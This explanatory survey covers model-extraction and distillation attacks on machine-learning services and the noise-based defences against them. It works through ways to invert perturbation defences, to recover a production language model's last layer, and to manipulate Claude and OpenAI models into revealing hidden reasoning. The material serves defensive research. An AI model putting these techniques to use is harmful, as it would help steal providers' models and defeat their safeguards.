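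The perturbation contains no randomness, and an attacker can undo it, though Yang and colleagues' attackers did not try. No returned probability can be lower than r/(1+10r), which is 1/12 for r = 0.5. The attacker finds the lowest value m among many answers, calculates r = m/(1−10m), and recovers each original probability by multiplying the returned one by 1+10r and subtracting r. The recovered probabilities match the originals except for rounding errors, which this calculation magnifies sixfold for r = 0.5.

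An attacker who uses only labels doesn't need this correction. Oliynyk and colleagues' clone reached 78.5% with 10,000 generated images and no probabilities. That attack would end long before the cut-off, and Model-Guardian would leave all its labels unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested the attack against Model-Guardian, but the query counts suggest that the defence works against attacks that need millions of queries and not against those that need far fewer. Oliynyk and colleagues also argue that a monitor shouldn't treat realistic images from the target's own subject area as suspicious, because it would then flag legitimate customers too.

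They tested two defences that change labels directly, set to alter about 1% of the answers. In most cases the clone lost no more than one percentage point, which is roughly what one would expect with so few changed labels.

### The hate-speech experiment

Wang and colleagues compared independent and consistent perturbations on a more realistic task. Their target estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. They built it from a large language model and trained it on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The attacker sent 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 comments, either from the same collection or from a different one, and trained a small network on the answers. The server used one of five policies:

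- *No defence* returns the true probabilities.
- *Random Shuffle* sometimes rearranges the probabilities of the classes at random.
- *Deceptive Perturbation* is Lee and colleagues' method of lowering confidence.
- *Adaptive Misinformation* is Kariyappa and Qureshi's method of misleading on uncertain inputs.
- *Misleading Shift* moves every answer towards the class that is most common among the queries.

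Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a clone with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, an attacker could reach 90% of the target's performance for about $10, or about $50 using comments from the other collection. Labelling the original training data by hand at one cent per example would have cost over $1,000.

Random Shuffle and Deceptive Perturbation barely hindered the attacker. With two classes, a random rearrangement swaps the probabilities half the time. If the server shuffles 40% of its answers, it swaps 20% of them, and a true probability p becomes 0.2+0.6p on average. This average is above one half exactly when p is, so the clone still learns which comments the target classifies as toxic. The same holds for any shuffle rate below 100%, because the server would still swap fewer than half of its answers on average.

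Deceptive Perturbation was much less effective here than in Yang and colleagues' test, where it lowered the clone's accuracy by 20 points. The attacks may explain the difference. DFME learns from small changes in the target's probabilities, which this defence can hide, while the hate-speech attacker only needs to know roughly how toxic each comment is. Adaptive Misinformation also had limited effect, especially when the attacker sent many queries or drew them from the same source as the training data.

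Misleading Shift worked far better. The clone classified almost every comment as normal, and its F1 score fell close to zero. The F1 score combines the share of toxic comments a detector flags with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, so a detector that flags nothing scores zero.

The method adds a constant δ to the logarithm of the majority class's probability, then rescales. With two classes, this changes the log-odds of "toxic", z = ln(p/(1−p)), to z−δ when most of the queries are normal. For δ = 3, the server returns 17% for a comment that the target scores as 80% likely to be toxic. The server in effect answers from a shifted function, so more queries only make the clone reproduce the shift more accurately.

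An attacker who suspected the shift could probably recover the original answers by adding δ back to every log-odds. Wang and colleagues did not test such an attacker, but there are at least two ways to find δ.

One attack exploits the rule that decides the direction of the shift. The attacker puts the same comment in two batches, one mostly normal and one mostly toxic, and gets back log-odds of z−δ and z+δ. The average of the two is the true value z, and half their difference is δ. If the server uses the same δ throughout, one pair is enough to correct every answer.

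A provider could prevent this by always shifting towards the same class. The attacker would then need some comments with known labels. If the target's probabilities are well calibrated, the attacker could estimate δ with a standard error of about 0.14 from 200 labelled comments that are hard for the target to classify. Those labels would cost $2 at one cent each, and the Wikipedia comments in this experiment already have human labels. This cost doesn't depend on how precise the clone must be, so a constant shift provides little lasting protection once the attacker knows its form. A shift that varied by topic would be harder to correct, because the attacker would need labelled examples for each topic.

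### Recovering the exact weights

Some attackers want the weights themselves. The best-developed attacks target *ReLU networks*, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within small regions of the input space, and its slope changes abruptly where a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these places can work out the weights one layer at a time.

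If the server returns only labels, the attacker has to find the neurons' switching points by looking for bends in the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued that the number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this for deep networks. They found that some neurons in trained networks almost never switch off. The attacker has to observe a neuron switching to recover its weights, and the number of queries this takes grows exponentially with depth. The attacker can't ignore these neurons, because their outputs affect every later layer.

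Ito and colleagues propose an attack that avoids the problem. It uses switching points in the next layer, which are easier to find, to deduce what the always-active neurons contribute. The resulting copy may not have the same weights as the target, but it gives the same outputs as long as those neurons stay active. The dispute is therefore mainly about recovering the exact weights, since an attacker may still be able to build a working copy with a practical number of queries.

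All of this assumes that the server always returns the target's true label. The theory for halfspaces suggests how noise would change the number of queries. Bisection takes about 30 queries to locate one boundary point to within a billionth of the starting interval. If each label were flipped independently with probability 10%, the minimum would rise only to about 56. If the flip rate instead rose linearly to one half at the boundary, the number of queries per point would grow as the square of the precision, to around 10¹⁸. A defence that adds more noise near the boundary should therefore stop exact recovery long before it stops someone from training an ordinary clone.

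When the server returns scores, the attack measures how quickly they change between nearby inputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes earlier work in which rounding the scores hid these small changes and disrupted the original attack. An adapted attack succeeded by comparing inputs further apart. If each score has an error of up to half a rounding unit u, a slope measured over a distance h has an error of up to u/h, so making the distance a thousand times longer makes the maximum error a thousand times smaller. The inputs must stay within a region where the network is linear, which limits h. Independent noise would leave the attacker with a similar choice between comparing inputs further apart and repeating queries more often, but the paper excludes output perturbation from its tests.

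### Noisy power measurements

Attackers with physical access to a device can get a different kind of noisy answer by measuring its chip's power consumption, which depends slightly on the numbers the chip is processing. An attacker can record the power during many runs, predict how it should vary for each guess at a weight, and keep the guess that best matches the recordings. Each recording, called a trace, corresponds to a query.

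*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated this attack on complete, trained networks. Without measurement noise, 5,000 traces were enough to make a working copy of an eight-layer image classifier. An 11-layer network took 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers. Deeper networks are harder to copy partly because the values in their later layers vary less from input to input, which makes wrong guesses harder to rule out.

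They then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the simulated traces of the eight-layer network.

| Noise level σ | Traces for a working copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 4 | About 200,000 |
| 8 | About 400,000 |
| 16 | More than 800,000 |

Qaiss and colleagues describe the first increase as about two orders of magnitude, although these figures give a factor of 40 at σ = 4 and 80 at σ = 8. The figures also don't establish their claim that the number of traces grows exponentially with the noise level. Doubling σ from 4 to 8 only doubled the number of traces, and the last entry is a lower bound that would fit several growth patterns. With simple averaging, each doubling of σ would require four times as many traces once noise dominates.

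By matching their simulation to earlier physical measurements, Qaiss and colleagues estimated that realistic noise was much stronger, with σ at about 850. At this noise level, with 12.24 million traces of a larger trained network, the attack recovered exactly only 34% of the weights in the first layer and under 2% in the second. On a network with random weights, when they gave the attack the correct earlier values at every step, it recovered 86% and 76%. Part of the gap comes from differences between the networks, but errors also accumulate because the attacker uses each recovered weight to predict the power consumption for the next one.

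## Evidence from deployed prediction services

An attacker posing as a customer of a commercial service has no access to its chips and sees only what the interface returns. In the published attack on commercial language models, the errors were mainly small numerical ones, which required few extra queries. Providers have since responded to extraction mostly by withholding information and blocking accounts rather than by adding noise. Live services therefore provide little direct evidence of how noise changes the number of queries an attacker needs.

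### What services return

In 2019, attackers could expect prediction services to return scores with their predictions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recorded that Google and Microsoft gave a confidence score with each prediction from a neural network, regression model or classifier. For decision trees and random forests, both services identified the exact leaf that the input had reached. Amazon supported fewer kinds of model but also gave scores.

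A language model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and there may be 100,000 of them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that, at the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a *logit bias* to raise or lower the logits of up to 300 tokens by as much as 100 each.

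By late 2026, providers were more concerned with hiding the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the Claude API returns this reasoning only in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with their next message so the model can continue from them. Distillers had found that editing the conversation before a block could make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. The server now returns an error if the earlier messages have changed. This check applies to all accounts on the two newest models, but on four older models it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

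### Recovering one layer of a production model

Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's log-probabilities to extract the last layer of several commercial models. This layer multiplies h internal numbers, where h is the network's width, by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token. Because those h numbers determine every logit, once an attacker has the logits for more than h prompts, each new list of logits is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of linearly independent lists reveals h, and the lists also give W up to multiplication by an unknown h×h matrix. Some ambiguity always remains, because networks with different last layers can give identical answers.

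The interface reported only five log-probabilities, so the attacker used the logit bias to push four chosen tokens to the top alongside a reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability from the other four gave four logits per query. OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed the widths.

| Model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Queries to find W | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
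| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | Under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | Under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | Under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

The typical error in the entries of W was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. The attack therefore copied a small part of each model precisely, but Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to other layers.

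The answers contained numerical errors, because servers may store numbers with only 16 or even 8 bits. These errors make every new list look slightly independent of the others. The attack therefore measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction and estimates the width from the position of the sharpest drop. In tests on six open models, this estimate was within one of the true width for five of them.

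The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but appeared to have 757. The 11 missing directions reappeared at higher numerical precision, though they were much weaker than the rest. The attacker had correctly measured the model as it ran, but limited precision consistently hid those directions. Repeating the queries would not have corrected this persistent error.

The damage from small errors depends greatly on how the attacker uses the answers. Subtracting a reference token's score at worst adds two errors together. Another attack needs only the top token's log-probability. The attacker lowers another token's logit by 1 and measures how much the top token's log-probability rises. If the lowered token has probability p, the rise is only about 0.63p. If the answers are off by one part in a million, the attacker learns almost nothing about tokens with probabilities below one in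 a million.

| Method | What the interface returns | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens against a reference | Five log-probabilities | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Five tokens, solving equations | Five log-probabilities | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Change in the top token | One log-probability | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Bisection, one token at a time | The chosen token | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Bisection, many tokens at once | The chosen token | 18.0 | 3.7 |

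The second method should need only 0.2 queries per logit. In practice it magnified rounding errors so much that the attacker sometimes had to adjust the bias and query again.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities, and Google also changed its interface. An attacker with a logit bias but no log-probabilities can still raise a token's logit until the model switches to it, as in the last two rows of the table. The better of these two attacks takes about 15 times as many queries as the best attack with log-probabilities and is somewhat less precise. By a counting argument, each further bit of precision requires at least about 0.12 more queries per logit. The number of queries therefore grows logarithmically with precision, as it does for a linear classifier that returns only labels.

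Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding noise to the logits, but warn that this could make the model less useful. Another of their proposals is to disguise the model's width by adding columns to W and multiplying them by random numbers, which can make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. The server would probably have to derive those numbers from the prompt, because an attacker needs many queries to collect all the logits for one prompt and would see inconsistent answers if the numbers changed between queries.

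### Sampled text as noisy feedback

The bisection attacks assume *temperature zero*, a setting at which the server always returns the most likely token. At temperature one, the server draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. An attacker can still estimate a token's probability p by repeating a prompt and counting how often the token appears, but reaching a standard error of ε takes p(1−p)/ε² samples. For p = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,100 samples, whereas a single returned log-probability would be enough. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes 210,000 samples.

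The probabilities of rare tokens take far more samples to estimate. Estimating a probability of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples, and one in a million takes about 100 million.

A logit bias helps with rare tokens, because the attacker can raise two tokens so far above the rest that only those two ever appear. If their adjusted logits differ by a small amount g, the less likely token appears with probability about ½ − g/4. The flip rate therefore rises linearly to one half as g shrinks to zero, which is the same kind of boundary noise as in the randomised classifier. Measuring g to a standard error of a takes about 4/a² samples, or 4 million for a = 0.001. At temperature zero, bisection over a range of 100 reaches the same precision in 17 queries.

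Sampling changes how the number of queries grows, without harming customers who want varied text. But customers who want reproducible answers ask for temperature zero, and a service that offers it gives attackers nearly noise-free labels.

Sampling is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who trains a clone on the sampled text. Each token is drawn from the target's distribution, so standard training moves the clone towards the target's true probabilities as the randomness averages out over many different contexts.

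### Identical requests with different answers

Even at temperature zero, a service may give different answers to the same request, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Language models usually run with far fewer digits, so their rounding errors are larger. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can then produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the service is.

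These differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. They affect long answers more, because each token depends on the ones before it and a single switch can alter everything that follows. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of switching, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one switch.

Errors affect an attacker less when each query asks for only one token. They are again boundary noise, but they occur in a very narrow strip. If logits vary by about 0.001 between runs, bisection works normally until its precision ε approaches that value, after which the number of queries starts to grow as 1/ε². Majority voting helps only partly, because repeated queries sent close together may run under the same conditions and share an error. Spreading them over the day should make their errors more independent.

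Large extractions take long enough that persistent errors from silent model updates matter. At 100 queries a second, 400 million queries take 46 days.

A model update disrupts the last-layer attack only if it changes the last-layer weights W, because otherwise old and new logits still lie in the same h-dimensional space. If W changes, old and new logits together can span up to 2h dimensions, so the model may look twice as wide as it is. An attacker could detect the change by sending the same few reference prompts every day, then discard the older answers. Restarting after one update would at most double the number of queries. A provider could prevent the attacker from ever finishing by replacing W at intervals shorter than the time the attack takes.

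### Distillation campaigns

Most large-scale copying of language models uses *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies also routinely and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

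Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. These counts cannot be compared with query counts for classifiers, because one exchange can contain thousands of tokens of text and reasoning rather than a single label.

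Mei and colleagues thought that evading their detector would take thousands of accounts, which distillers can easily get. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with traffic from unrelated customers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar problem in which, beginning in early July 2026, operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's later *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists its defences as model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

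Some providers alter what they return. In February 2026 Anthropic was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers. One way is to show a summary instead of the full reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, gives the results of Anthropic's own test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

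This is unusually direct evidence that altered answers make a worse clone, but it doesn't show how many more answers would make up the difference. To find out, Anthropic would have to train on more and more summaries until the score either reached 80.4% or stopped rising. Summaries also differ from random noise, because if they always leave out the same kind of detail, averaging over more of them won't restore it.

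In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same change as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted. 许 reports that the measures include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and began charging for blocked requests.

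If distillers had kept sending the same number of requests, they would now need 10 to 100 times as many requests to get each token of reasoning. But bans and charges probably reduced the number of requests too, so the true increase could be much smaller. The estimate also leaves out any distillers that Anthropic failed to recognise.

Attackers adapt to altered answers as well as to bans. A September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese distillation campaigns reports that distillers check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. When a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. Distillers who can recognise altered answers can discard them, so they pay for more queries but avoid training on the errors.

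The quality of the resulting clones is seldom known. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that a distilled model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power is available for training. Companies also train on their own data, so a new model's benchmark score doesn't show how much of its performance came from distillation. The newsletter Interconnects treats the size of distillation's benefit as the central question about the campaigns reported in February.

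Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the noise on a live service and measures how many more queries an attack needs. One obstacle is cost. Even with OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran only their most efficient attack on the commercial models, because the others would have cost significantly more. If noise forced an attacker to repeat every query 100 times, the estimated cost of their attack on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would rise from $2,000 to $200,000. A provider could run the noise experiment on its own servers and pay only for the computing.
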